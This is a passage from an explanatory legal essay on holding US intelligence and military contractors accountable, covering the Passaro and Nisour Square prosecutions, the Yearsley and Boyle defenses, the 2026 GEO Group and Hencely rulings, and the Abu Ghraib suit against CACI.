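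A jury convicted Passaro in 2006 of one felony assault and three misdemeanors. Wali's family had taken his body away and refused an autopsy, so prosecutors could not prove what killed him and did not charge Passaro with the death. The trial judge first sentenced him to 100 months, but the appeals court ordered a new sentencing because the judge had not properly explained his reasons. According to the Justice Department's *Government Contract Employee Re-Sentenced for Assault Charge* (2010), the new sentence was 80 months.

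### The Nisour Square shootings

On September 16, 2007, Blackwater guards working for the State Department stopped traffic at Nisour Square in Baghdad and opened fire on civilians, killing or wounding at least 31 people. Their convoy had gone there against orders after a car bomb exploded near a diplomat whom another Blackwater team was protecting. The guards were not intelligence contractors, but their case became the main test of how far the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) extends beyond the Defense Department.

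The Blackwater guards argued that protecting diplomats was the State Department's business. The D.C. Circuit ruled that their work also supported the military's mission, which by 2007 included rebuilding Iraq. The diplomats were helping with the rebuilding, and Blackwater had freed Army platoons that would otherwise have had to escort them. Prosecutors had to show only that the guards' employment supported the mission at the time, not that the shooting itself did.

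Defense lawyers thought this stretched the statute too far, and *United States v. Slatten*, a brief from their national association, NACDL, argued that it violated the presumption against applying US law abroad. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2018. The appeals court had left open how MEJA applies to less obvious cases, such as a State Department food-service contractor who assaults someone off duty. By the court's reasoning, MEJA would almost certainly cover a CIA contractor questioning captured insurgents for US troops, but it might not cover one working at a secret prison in a country without a US military operation.

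In 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder, and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and other crimes. Slatten received a life sentence and the others 30 years and a day. The appeals court then ordered a separate trial for Slatten, because the jury had not heard a colleague's statements that he himself had fired first. It also found the others' mandatory 30-year sentences cruel and unusual. Slatten's next trial ended without a verdict, but another jury convicted him in late 2018 and he again received a life sentence. The other three received new sentences of about 12.5 to 15 years, according to the Justice Department's *Former Blackwater Employee Re-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019).

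President Trump gave all four men full pardons on December 22, 2020. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2020) cited their military service, the appeals court's ruling on Slatten's first trial, and a recent disclosure that the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. That disclosure was a fair reason to re-examine evidence he had collected. But other evidence came from Blackwater's own men, including Jeremy Ridgeway, who had pleaded guilty. A new jury had convicted Slatten after the appeal, and the judge who resentenced the other three rejected any doubt about their guilt.

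The pardons ended a case that had taken 13 years. Trump had also pardoned two Army officers in 2019, one convicted of murder in Afghanistan and the other awaiting trial for murder there.

### Foreign evidence, secrets and official approval

Prosecutors need witnesses as well as a law that covers the crime. Many of the Nisour Square witnesses lived in Iraq, and the government had to bring them to Washington to testify. American witnesses were especially valuable in both that case and the Passaro case, in which the guards and translator who had watched Passaro beat Wali described it to the jury.

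The State Department also damaged the Nisour Square case by requiring the guards to give statements soon after the shooting so it could quickly learn what had happened. Prosecutors may not use a compelled statement, even indirectly, against the person who made it. Some grand jury witnesses had relied on the statements, so a judge dismissed all the charges in 2009. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and the Justice Department started again with new prosecutors and a new grand jury. By then the time limit for charging Slatten with manslaughter had passed, so prosecutors charged him with murder, which has no time limit. An agency that questions its own employees under threat of dismissal can cause the same problem.

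Secrecy can also complicate a prosecution, because prosecutors may have to drop charges if a defendant shows that he needs secret evidence and the agency refuses to release it. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge examine such evidence in private, decide whether the defendant needs it, and allow the government to give the jury a summary. In Passaro's case, the judge read the CIA's full interrogation policy and admitted a censored summary. Passaro complained that the government had used the act to hide proof that his superiors approved of what he did. Motz acknowledged that secrecy could make such proof hard to get, but noted that he had not pointed to even one conversation or document.

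Official approval can be a complete defense if the person who gave it had the authority to. Passaro's two direct superiors testified that they had never authorized his methods, and another contractor said the CIA did not allow interrogators to strike prisoners. James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen were in a much stronger position because the Justice Department had approved the techniques they proposed for the CIA. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 gives a defense to Americans who interrogated suspected terrorists for the government, if officials had authorized their methods and found them lawful, and if a sensible person would not have known they were unlawful. It covers government employees and "other agents," which can include contractors. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said he would not prosecute interrogators who had stayed within the Justice Department's legal advice in good faith.

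Approval therefore protects both employees and contractors. Passaro had exceeded his instructions at a remote base, which made him much easier to prosecute than anyone who had designed or approved the CIA's program.

### Attempts to close the gap

The House passed a bill in 2007 to extend MEJA to any agency's contractors working in or near an area where US forces were conducting a contingency operation. The Bush administration objected that it was vague, covered too many crimes and would burden the Defense Department, and the Senate did not act on it.

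Representative David Price and Senator Patrick Leahy then proposed a separate Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act* (2013), their 2011 bills would have covered employees and contractors of every agency except the Defense Department, whether or not they supported a military mission. The bills listed crimes including murder and assault. They would also have required the Attorney General to assign enough investigators and paused the time limits for prosecution while a suspect was abroad.

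Both bills exempted authorized intelligence activities, as successive administrations had wanted. The House version required that the activity be "conducted" in accordance with applicable law, while the Senate version required only that it be "authorized" that way. A contractor who broke the law during a properly approved operation would therefore have had a stronger claim to the exemption under the Senate version. Neither version would have protected someone like Passaro, whose beatings nobody had approved, but a contractor who used an approved technique might still have been exempt.

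The Senate Judiciary Committee approved Leahy's bill in June 2011, but neither chamber passed it, and another attempt failed in 2014. In 2016 Congress passed a much narrower law covering certain US border personnel stationed in Canada. Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 3267* shows that MEJA's definition of who works for the armed forces has not changed since 2004, so the gap remains for CIA staff and contractors outside military missions.

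### Prosecutions for leaks and for abuse

The best-known cases fit a complaint critics often make, that contractors go to prison for leaking secrets but rarely for abusing people. Harold Martin and Charles Littlejohn went to prison for taking secret or confidential records, and Edward Snowden still faces charges, while Passaro is the only contractor known to have gone to prison for abusing a prisoner on the CIA's behalf. These are only the cases that became public, however. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many leaks and assaults agencies reported to prosecutors, and no official count of both exists.

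Leaks are usually easier to prove. The leaker has often copied files from a government computer in the United States, leaving a record of who opened them and when. Prosecutors rarely need foreign witnesses, and a leaker can seldom claim that his boss approved. The agency also sees itself as the victim and wants the leaker caught. Even so, many leakers are never identified, and a trial may expose more secrets. In the prosecution of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, the *Government's Motion in Limine to Admit Exhibits 129 Through 132* (2011) proposed using summaries of classified exhibits. The alternative was the "silent witness rule," under which witnesses and jurors can read a document that the public cannot see.

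Passaro's prosecution in some ways resembled a leak case more than a typical abuse case, because the witnesses were mostly on the American side and the CIA disowned what he had done. This suggests that the difficulty of proving abuse explains much of the imbalance, though probably not all of it. The evidence from Abu Ghraib was strong enough to convict soldiers, yet civilian prosecutors charged none of the contractors there. An agency also has less reason to help with a trial that may expose its own decisions than with one that punishes someone for betraying it.

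The imbalance is at least as clear among the CIA's own staff. No CIA officer went to prison for abusing a detainee in the agency's program, but John Kiriakou, a former officer who had spoken publicly about waterboarding, was sentenced to 30 months in prison for revealing a covert colleague's name.

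## When a contractor can be sued and which defenses it has

Injured people can sue a contractor for damages even when prosecutors bring no charges. A lawsuit requires less proof than a criminal case, and a court can order a company to pay even if no individual has committed a crime. Most of these suits rely on tort law, which is mostly state law and covers civil wrongs such as negligence and assault. In principle, contractors face more liability under tort law than government employees do.

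### Suing an employee and suing a contractor

If a CIA employee on an official errand in Virginia runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian generally cannot sue the driver. As Judge Merrick Garland explained in his dissent in *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), under the Westfall Act the United States replaces the employee as defendant once the Attorney General certifies that the employee was acting within the scope of the job. The case then proceeds under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' wrongs. A judge decides it without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

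Courts can interpret the scope of a job broadly. In the District of Columbia, it can include an assault that grew out of a dispute begun on the employer's behalf. An injured person may still sue an employee personally for violating the Constitution, but the Supreme Court has made such suits very hard to bring.

The Federal Tort Claims Act also preserves the government's immunity for officials' discretionary decisions, the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime, any claim that arises in a foreign country, and most assaults by employees who are not law enforcement officers. When one of these exceptions applies, the injured person loses the claim against the United States and still cannot sue the employee. A prisoner beaten by a CIA officer abroad may therefore have nobody to sue in tort.

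The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes "any contractor with the United States" from its definition of a federal agency, so it does not make the government liable for a contractor's wrongs. The Westfall Act uses the same definition, so contract staff do not get the immunity that federal employees have.

| Injury | If a government employee caused it | If a contract worker caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless driving on the job in Virginia | The victim can sue the United States | The victim can sue the company and the driver |
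| Beating a prisoner during questioning abroad | Usually nobody to sue in tort | The victim can sue the company and the interrogator, unless they have a defense |

Contractors have tried for decades to narrow this difference in court, relying mainly on two Supreme Court decisions, one about a flooded farm and the other about a helicopter hatch.

### The Yearsley defense

The government once hired a construction company, W. A. Ross, to redirect the Missouri River so that boats could use it more easily. The company built dikes where its contract specified, and the river washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's farm. The family sued the company and lost in the Supreme Court in 1940. The Court explained in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) that, under the 1940 ruling, a contractor that carries out the government's orders is liable only if it exceeded its authority or the government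 had not validly given it that authority.

The second condition could matter a great deal in intelligence work. Suppose an agency orders a company to copy a set of phone records, and the company does exactly that. If the agency had no legal power to give the order, the Yearsley defense fails even though the company followed its instructions. The company therefore bears some of the risk that the agency's lawyers are wrong. Congress can remove that risk, as it did in 2008 for telephone companies that had relied on written assurances of legality when they helped with surveillance after September 11.

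### Boyle preemption

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. According to Justice Antonin Scalia's 1988 opinion for the Supreme Court in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, under Virginia law, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, which made it useless under water.

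The military's contract required a hatch that opened outward, so Sikorsky could not obey both the contract and the duty that Boyle's father said Virginia law imposed. The Court ruled that federal law can displace, or preempt, state law in such a conflict. It took the limits of this rule from the Federal Tort Claims Act's exception for discretionary decisions. Choosing a helicopter design is such a decision, so nobody can sue the government over it. If people could sue the manufacturer instead, the government would still pay through higher prices.

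Boyle preemption has three conditions:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that a government official, and not just the company, considered the disputed feature. Without the third, a manufacturer might keep quiet about a danger to preserve its defense.

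The Court contrasted the helicopter with an air conditioner. If the government orders a unit and specifies its cooling capacity but not its design, a state can require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can include it and still deliver what it promised.

These conditions suit manufacturers. A firm that builds a satellite camera to an agency's drawings might meet all three, but one that supplies forty analysts has only a contract describing the work. Some lower courts concluded that Boyle preemption did not cover services at all. Others extended it to services, and the D.C. Circuit went furthest in a case about Abu Ghraib.

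### The wartime rule in Saleh v. Titan

Former prisoners and widows of other prisoners sued CACI and Titan, alleging that the companies' employees had beaten prisoners, given them electric shocks and set dogs on them. The trial judge would dismiss the state-law claims only if the contractors' employees had worked under the military's "direct command and exclusive operational control." He found that Titan's interpreters had, and called them "soldiers in all but name." He let the case against CACI continue because its interrogators also reported abuse to the company, and its site manager said he could forbid interrogations that broke the company's ethics policy.

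In 2009 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for both companies. Judge Laurence Silberman relied on the exception for combatant activities, which had played no part in *Boyle*. He reasoned that tort law exists to discourage risky behavior and that war consists of risky behavior, so Congress must have wanted to keep tort law off the battlefield altogether. Under his rule, courts had to dismiss state tort claims if a contractor was "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority" and the claims arose from that work, even if no one in the military had ordered or permitted the abuse.

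Silberman rightly objected that the trial judge's test gave companies a reason to discourage reports of abuse, since reports made to a company counted as evidence that it was in control. But his own rule created a worse incentive, because it removed the threat of state tort damages whether or not a company tried to prevent abuse.

He answered that other remedies remained, including criminal charges, contract penalties and Army payments under the Foreign Claims Act. But by his own account, the government had brought no charges and taken no contract action against either company. He noted that Haidar Saleh, a plaintiff, had received $5,000 from the Army, although an Army investigation indicated that nobody had interrogated or abused him. Garland pointed out that nobody has a right to these payments, which officials can refuse for any reason.

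Garland's dissent began with the text of the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes contractors. Nobody claimed that the government had ordered the brutality, so CACI and Titan could have obeyed both their contracts and state law. As for military command, an Army manual stated that only a contractor supervises its employees. The majority's rule even gave contractors more protection than soldiers, who need the Attorney General's certification before the United States replaces them as the defendant in a lawsuit. Garland warned that the rule would also apply if the victims were American soldiers whom the contractors had been hired to support.

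The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2011. The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas, adopted the same test in 2014. Three other prisoners later won damages from CACI in *Al Shimari v. CACI* under the Alien Tort Statute, a federal law on claims by foreigners.

### No early appeal after GEO Group

The Supreme Court took up contractors' defenses again in 2026. Its first ruling, on February 25, concerned when a company can appeal, which often determines how much the company spends on a lawsuit.

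GEO Group runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado, under a federal contract. Alejandro Menocal, a detainee there in 2014, sued on behalf of the detainees over two work policies. One made detainees clean common areas without pay and punished refusal with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid them $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. Menocal argued that the first was forced labor and that the second had unjustly enriched the company.

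GEO invoked the Yearsley defense, but the trial judge found nothing in the contract that instructed the company to adopt these policies. GEO had developed them itself. It then tried to appeal before trial. Appeals courts had split five to three over whether contractors could do this, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to settle the question.

The answer depended on whether *Yearsley* had created an immunity or a defense. Justice Elena Kagan explained that immunity protects someone from a lawsuit whether or not he broke the law. That protection includes the right not to stand trial, which an appeal after the trial comes too late to restore. Someone with a defense argues that he did nothing wrong, and if the trial judge mistakenly rejects the defense, an appeals court can cancel the damages later. A contractor invoking *Yearsley* argues that it followed lawful orders, so the Court classed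 *Yearsley* as a defense, and GEO had to wait to appeal.

Kagan found a long line of cases in which the Supreme Court had refused to let people who work for the government claim its immunity. GEO's lawyer, Dominic Draye, had told the Court that the government "can act only through agents, either employees or non-employee contractors." It does seem odd that the same conduct should have different legal consequences depending on which of the two is responsible, but Congress chose to protect employees in the Westfall Act and left contractors out.

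All nine justices agreed on the result. A trial judge can still certify an unusually difficult and important issue for immediate appeal, which is how CACI got its early appeal in *Saleh*. Justice Samuel Alito added that contractors can often claim qualified immunity, a separate protection that government officials use against claims that they violated someone's federal rights. It covers "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law," and a defendant can appeal immediately if a judge denies it. The Court has not decided whether companies can claim it, as opposed to the individuals who work for them.

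The ruling gives plaintiffs more bargaining power because a company that loses on the Yearsley defense before trial must now pay for the trial or settle, even if it believes an appeals court would eventually agree with it. Delay had also hurt plaintiffs. Menocal's case had still not reached trial more than eleven years after he sued.

### The bombing at Bagram

The second ruling, on April 22, arose from a suicide bombing on Veterans Day 2016 at Bagram Airfield, then the largest US base in Afghanistan.

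The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked on the base. The military's "Afghan First" policy required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible to help the economy and stabilize the government. Military screeners learned that Nayeb had once been involved with the Taliban and approved him anyway. A subcontractor of Fluor, a large engineering company, then gave him a job in the vehicle yard.

Base rules required Fluor to escort workers like Nayeb everywhere except at their work sites and to keep them in constant view. The Army's investigation, which the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) quotes at length, found that Fluor did this badly. Nayeb slept on the job and disappeared from his work area, but the company did not discipline him adequately. He checked out tools he did not need and used them to build a bomb inside the base. At the end of a shift, Fluor relied on a sign-out sheet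 kept by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him to the gate. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing.

Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, saw Nayeb walking toward the crowd at a 5-kilometer race and tried to question him. Nayeb detonated his vest, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a far greater tragedy. He suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and is permanently disabled.

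Hencely could not sue the government, which is immune from suits by soldiers over injuries suffered in the course of their service. He sued Fluor under the law of South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are located, for negligence in supervising Nayeb, keeping him on and giving him tools. The trial court and the Fourth Circuit dismissed the case under the rule from *Saleh*. Garland had predicted that an American soldier would lose a claim much like this one against a company that supported the Army.

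### Why the majority let Hencely sue

The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, looked first for a law that barred the suit and found none. The Constitution doesn't expressly bar it, and the Federal Tort Claims Act's exception for combatant activities doesn't apply to suits against contractors.

The remaining defense was *Boyle*, which Thomas read as protecting a contractor only when the government told it to do the very thing the plaintiff complains about. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans. It had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb alone for an hour, and according to the Army it had required Fluor to supervise him. Fluor could have satisfied both South Carolina law and its contract by supervising him properly. Thomas quoted Garland's dissent in *Saleh* and agreed that a contract like this one resembled the air conditioner in *Boyle* rather than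 the helicopter.

He then rejected the idea that war changes the analysis. The combatant activities exception protects the military's own decisions, so any similar protection for contractors could cover only conduct that a court can fairly treat as the military's own. The Fourth Circuit had dismissed Hencely's suit even though it concluded that a court could decide his claims without judging whether military decisions were reasonable.

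Fluor and the Trump administration also argued that state tort law cannot apply in a combat zone because the Constitution gives the power to wage war to Congress and the President. Thomas responded by citing earlier cases. In 1804 the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, even though he was following orders, because the orders went beyond what the law allowed. During the Second World War, the Court let Pennsylvania enforce its milk prices against a company that supplied an Army base.

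In Thomas's view, Fluor should not have been surprised, because the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 that they were responsible for their employees' negligence and should not expect the government's immunity to protect them.

The Court sent the case back without finding Fluor liable. It assumed, as the Fourth Circuit had, that the company had violated its instructions, so Hencely still has to prove his claims. But the decision ends the automatic wartime protection that *Saleh* had given contractors. In an August 2026 analysis, the Congressional Research Service concludes that the ruling overrides the tests used in the D.C., Third and Fourth Circuits. The ruling came too late for the plaintiffs in *Saleh*, whose case had ended 15 years earlier.

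### Alito's dissent

Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had been in the majority in *Saleh* as an appeals court judge. Alito argued that the Constitution gives the federal government exclusive power over war, so state law cannot substantially interfere with how it conducts a war. He did not defend the *Saleh* formula or rely on *Boyle*.

His best argument was that a trial might lead the jury to judge the Afghan First policy, which military leaders had adopted knowing that it carried some risk. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military shared the blame, because the military is immune. Fluor would therefore try to show that the military was entirely at fault. It could ask why officers had cleared a former Taliban member to enter a base that the Taliban kept attacking, and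 demand secret documents and officers' testimony.

Alito also expected contractors in combat zones to hesitate over military orders while they considered how a jury might judge them years later. He was also concerned that, because the injury happened in Afghanistan, South Carolina's choice-of-law rules might require the court to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016. Thomas considered the question of Afghan law academic because both sides had invoked South Carolina law.

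The concern that a trial would involve judging military decisions is harder to dismiss. The Fourth Circuit thought a court could decide Hencely's claims without judging those decisions, but Fluor could still raise them in its own defense. Still, it seems strange for a company to escape a lawsuit because it plans to blame someone else. A contractor could then gain protection by accusing the military, however weak the accusation. A judge can exclude evidence about policy that has little to do with whether Fluor watched Nayeb.

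Alito left open whether Hencely could sue under federal tort law instead. But Garland had noted in *Saleh* that there is no general federal tort law for such cases, so the dissent's approach would probably have left Hencely with no claim unless judges or Congress created one.

### One accident in three versions

A hypothetical case shows how much a contractor's liability depends on the government's instructions. An intelligence agency hires a company to test a radio jammer at a site in Nevada. The jamming shuts down a heart monitor in a clinic two miles away, and a patient suffers brain damage before a nurse notices.

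In the first version, the agency ordered the company to transmit at full power at noon. Officials knew about the clinic and decided that the test was worth the risk. Because the company did exactly as it was told, it has a strong Yearsley defense if the agency had the legal authority to run the test. The patient could sue the United States, but the government would reply that its officials had made a discretionary decision, so the patient may get nothing.

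In the second version, the agency asked for a test by Friday and let the company choose the power and timing. The company used full power without checking what was nearby. As in the air conditioner example, the contract left room for a safer choice. The company can be liable for negligence because it could have used less power or called the clinic first and still delivered the test on time.

In the third version, the agency tells the company to stay below a tenth of full power, but a technician who is behind schedule ignores the limit. The company has no Yearsley defense because it exceeded its authority, and after *Hencely* it could not avoid liability by showing that the test was part of a war effort.

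Compare what would happen if the agency's own technicians had run the jammer:

| What the agency did | Company ran the test | Agency's employees ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered full power | Company probably not liable if the order was lawful | United States probably immune |
| Left the choice open | Company can be liable | United States can be liable, unless the choice involved a policy judgment |
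| Set a limit that the technician broke | Company can be liable | United States can be liable |

In the first and third versions, the patient has about the same chance of compensation whether a company or the government ran the test. In the second, the patient may have a better chance against a company, because the government can claim that its employees were exercising discretion. The technicians' positions differ more, because the patient can sue a careless contract technician personally but usually not a careless government technician.

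Real cases will often fall between these versions. Suppose the company chose full power itself and wrote that into a test plan, which an official signed. The case is closer to the first version if the official understood and accepted the risk, and closer to the second if he signed without reading the plan. Under *Boyle*, a company can help write the specifications and keep its protection only if an official made the final judgment. A signature alone is weak evidence of that judgment, as it is under the rules on inherently governmental work.

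### When the instructions are secret

The patient in Nevada will not know which version is true. The contract, the test plan and the agency's messages to the company may all be classified, and the patient may not even learn that a jammer caused the failure.

If the patient does sue, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would harm national security. The judge may then let the case continue without that evidence, or dismiss the case if the company needs the evidence for a valid defense or if any trial would risk exposing secrets. The rule makes sense in the first version, where a company that obeyed a lawful order might otherwise lose because it could not show the order to the jury, but in the third version it can also protect a company that disobeyed.

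Five men sued an intelligence contractor, the Boeing subsidiary Jeppesen Dataplan, alleging that it had arranged flights on which the CIA sent them to be tortured. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss the case because it saw no way to try it without risking the exposure of state secrets. No court decided what the CIA had told the company or whether the company had done what the men alleged.

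Agencies have their own interest in whether a contractor is found to have followed orders. If an agency ordered the harmful act, releasing the order exposes its officials to criticism. If the company disobeyed, the agency may want to say so, but not if that means admitting that it supervised the company badly or that the program exists. The agency also holds most of the records, which gives it considerable influence over which version of events a court can hear.

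Hencely's lawyers could build their case on the report of an Army investigation, which named Fluor as primarily responsible for the bombing and set out which instructions the company had broken. After *Hencely*, a victim of a classified program would have the same right to sue but might never see such a report. Even in Hencely's case, according to Alito, the government had not ruled out invoking the privilege. He fairly described the trial as likely to involve sensitive documents.

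### Higher prices and second-guessed decisions

Contractors make two practical arguments against liability. The first is that taxpayers end up paying, because a company that expects lawsuits will buy insurance and raise its prices. Under a contract that reimburses costs, it may be able to bill the government for the premiums directly. The second, which Silberman also made, is that some firms might refuse to send staff to dangerous places.

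A higher price for the government is not by itself a reason to set state law aside. In *Boyle*, the Court accepted that contractors would pass on the cost of liability, but it still thought that protecting them from every suit by military personnel would be "too broad." In *Hencely*, Thomas relied on older cases in which states had taxed or regulated federal contractors even though this made their work more expensive.

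The price argument is also weaker than it looks for work inside the United States. Taxpayers usually pay the damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act if a government driver hits a pedestrian, and they pay through the price of the contract if the driver works for a contractor. Without contractor liability, the pedestrian would bear the cost, and contracting would look cheaper than it is. The argument is stronger abroad and in combat, where the government would owe nothing in tort for its own employees' acts, so a contractor's liability is an additional expense. But liability also gives the company a financial reason to supervise its staff, which the Army found Fluor had failed to do.

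The other argument is that lawsuits let judges and juries second-guess military decisions. Silberman expected contractors and the military to blame each other in court, and officers to spend their time testifying. Garland replied that judges could postpone testimony until officers came home, or until the war ended if necessary, and could protect secret documents in the usual ways. Silberman called this an illusion. Courts had dismissed many of these cases before trial, so neither had much experience to cite, though Hencely's case may provide some.

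The majority protected the military's decisions but not the contractor's. That is a sensible line, though a court may have to examine some of the facts at trial before it can tell whose decision was at issue. Thomas also suggested that Congress was better suited than judges to make exceptions for war zones. Congress has already protected contractors in the atomic weapons testing program. The Congressional Research Service lists further options for Congress, including restoring the broad wartime protection, limiting it to contractors who were following specific commands, and ruling out any preemption based on combatant activities.

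## The Abu Ghraib lawsuit and the claims of foreign victims

The plaintiffs in *Saleh* never got a trial, but three other former Abu Ghraib prisoners did, and they won a $42 million verdict against CACI. The verdict was upheld on first appeal, but the Fourth Circuit threw out the case in August 2026. By then, the men's only remaining claims were under international law, brought through the Alien Tort Statute of 1789.

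### The Alien Tort Statute

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Tort Statute (ATS)* (2018), federal courts may hear a civil action under the statute if an alien brings it for a tort that violated the law of nations (an old name for international law) or a US treaty. The statute gives courts the power to hear these cases, but it doesn't list the wrongs for which someone can claim damages. Lawyers call the right to sue over a particular wrong a cause of action, and judges have argued for decades about whether they can supply one when Congress has not.

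Congress passed the statute after two diplomatic embarrassments, which the Supreme Court recounts in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Someone assaulted a French diplomat in Philadelphia, and a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. No federal court could hear a case about either incident. William Blackstone, an English jurist whose treatise early American lawyers knew well, had named three main offenses against the law of nations: violating safe conducts (promises of protected passage), infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

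Few people used the statute until 1980, when a federal appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a Paraguayan official for torture. Other victims of human rights abuses then brought their own suits. The Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in 2004, in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*. US drug agents had arranged for Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor, to be kidnapped and brought to the United States for trial. He sued one of the kidnappers, José Francisco Sosa, for arbitrary detention.

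Alvarez-Machain lost, but the Court did not rule out suits by others. Lower courts drew a two-step test from its opinion. First, the plaintiff had to show that the defendant broke a rule that civilized nations accepted and defined about as clearly as Blackstone's three offenses. Second, the judge had to decide whether it was wise to allow the suit when Congress had not authorized it. Torture seemed to pass the first step easily. Justice Scalia objected that a law that sets which cases courts may hear does not let them create new rights to sue.

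### How 20 claims became two

Suhail Al Shimari sued in June 2008, and three other former prisoners joined him. The case soon narrowed to one main defendant, CACI Premier Technology, the CACI subsidiary that had supplied the interrogators.

The plaintiffs began with 20 claims under the Alien Tort Statute and state injury law, including torture, war crimes, sexual assault and negligent hiring, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). In 2013 the trial judge dismissed the injury-law claims. He ruled that three of the men had sued too late under Virginia law, and that an order of the occupation authority in Iraq protected CACI from the fourth man's claims. The Fourth Circuit set that judgment aside a year later without deciding either point. A different trial judge, Leonie Brinkema, dismissed the common-law claims in January 2017,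 according to the case timeline in *Al Shimari, et al. v. CACI* by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the plaintiffs.

Before the trial, the court also dismissed the claims that CACI had tortured the men directly or had aided and abetted torture. That left conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Conspiracy suited the evidence because each member can be liable for what the others do. The plaintiffs had to prove that CACI interrogators had agreed with soldiers to abuse prisoners and that CACI was responsible for its interrogators, but not that a CACI interrogator had hit them.

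CACI complained that the plaintiffs had neither identified nor sued the soldiers who abused them. But the Westfall Act would very probably have protected the soldiers, so CACI was the only realistic defendant.

### Eighteen years in court

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | A Fourth Circuit panel ordered the case dismissed, following *Saleh*; the full court ruled that CACI had appealed too early |
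| 2013–2014 | The trial judge dismissed the case because the abuse happened abroad; the Fourth Circuit reversed |
| 2015–2016 | The trial judge ruled that the case raised political questions unfit for a court; the Fourth Circuit reversed |
| 2019–2021 | CACI appealed over immunity and lost; the Supreme Court declined to hear the case |
| May 2024 | The first jury could not agree after eight days of deliberation |
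| November 2024 | A second jury found CACI liable |
| March 2026 | The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict |
| August 2026 | The Fourth Circuit ordered the case dismissed |
| November 2026 | The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict |

The Supreme Court caused much of the delay by repeatedly narrowing the Alien Tort Statute. In 2013 it applied a presumption that the statute does not cover conduct abroad, in 2018 it excluded foreign corporations, and in 2021 it ruled that general corporate activity in the United States was not enough to sue under the statute. CACI asked for dismissal after each decision.

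CACI's own appeals also took years. Judge Brinkema had scheduled the trial for April 23, 2019, but CACI appealed after she rejected its claim to share the government's immunity, and the trial did not start until April 2024. *GEO Group* should now prevent most contractors from delaying a case this way.

CACI relied heavily at trial on the "borrowed servant" doctrine, under which an employer is not liable for workers it has lent to someone else who controls them. The second jury rejected this defense and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

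According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, a separate suit against the company that had bought Titan was settled in 2012. The settlement gave 71 former prisoners $5.28 million, an average of about $74,000 each. This appears to be the only money a contractor has paid to Abu Ghraib prisoners.

### Why the Fourth Circuit first upheld the verdict

The Fourth Circuit later withdrew its March 2026 opinion, but future plaintiffs will face many of the same defenses. CACI argued that the statute did not apply because the abuse happened in Iraq. Judge Henry Floyd, writing for the two-judge majority, rejected this argument for three reasons, as Just Security explains. First, the United States had controlled Abu Ghraib as completely as it controls Guantánamo Bay. Alternatively, no country was sovereign there during the occupation, so applying US law would not intrude on another country's sovereignty.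 Finally, some of the relevant conduct took place in the United States, including hiring, issuing security clearances and an attempted cover-up.

CACI also claimed to share the government's immunity. Floyd replied that the company had never argued that the government authorized the specific acts at issue. To win on this point, the company would have had to argue that the United States had ordered CACI's interrogators to take part in torture.

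Floyd also refused to overturn the verdict over state secrets, since the trial had already taken place without revealing any. He found that secrecy had not stopped CACI from disputing what happened to the men or its involvement. That is some evidence that courts can try such cases, though Abu Ghraib was unusually well documented.

Judge Marvin Quattlebaum dissented, on the grounds that the conduct was foreign and that the court had no business recognizing the conspiracy claims.

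### CACI's claim against the United States

In January 2018 CACI brought a claim against the United States, arguing that the government should reimburse it for any damages it had to pay. The argument was fair, since soldiers had inflicted much of the abuse for which the plaintiffs were suing CACI.

Judge Brinkema ruled against CACI in March 2019, dismissing its contract claim and giving the government judgment on the rest, though she did not accept that the United States was immune from claims over torture. In 2026 Floyd disagreed about immunity and concluded that CACI could not sue the government at all. When the Fourth Circuit later canceled the verdict, CACI had nothing left to recover, and the court dismissed its claim as moot.

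If the verdict had survived, CACI would therefore have paid alone for a wrong it committed with others. James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen's company had protected itself better by getting the CIA to agree in advance to cover legal costs.

### Cisco v. Doe

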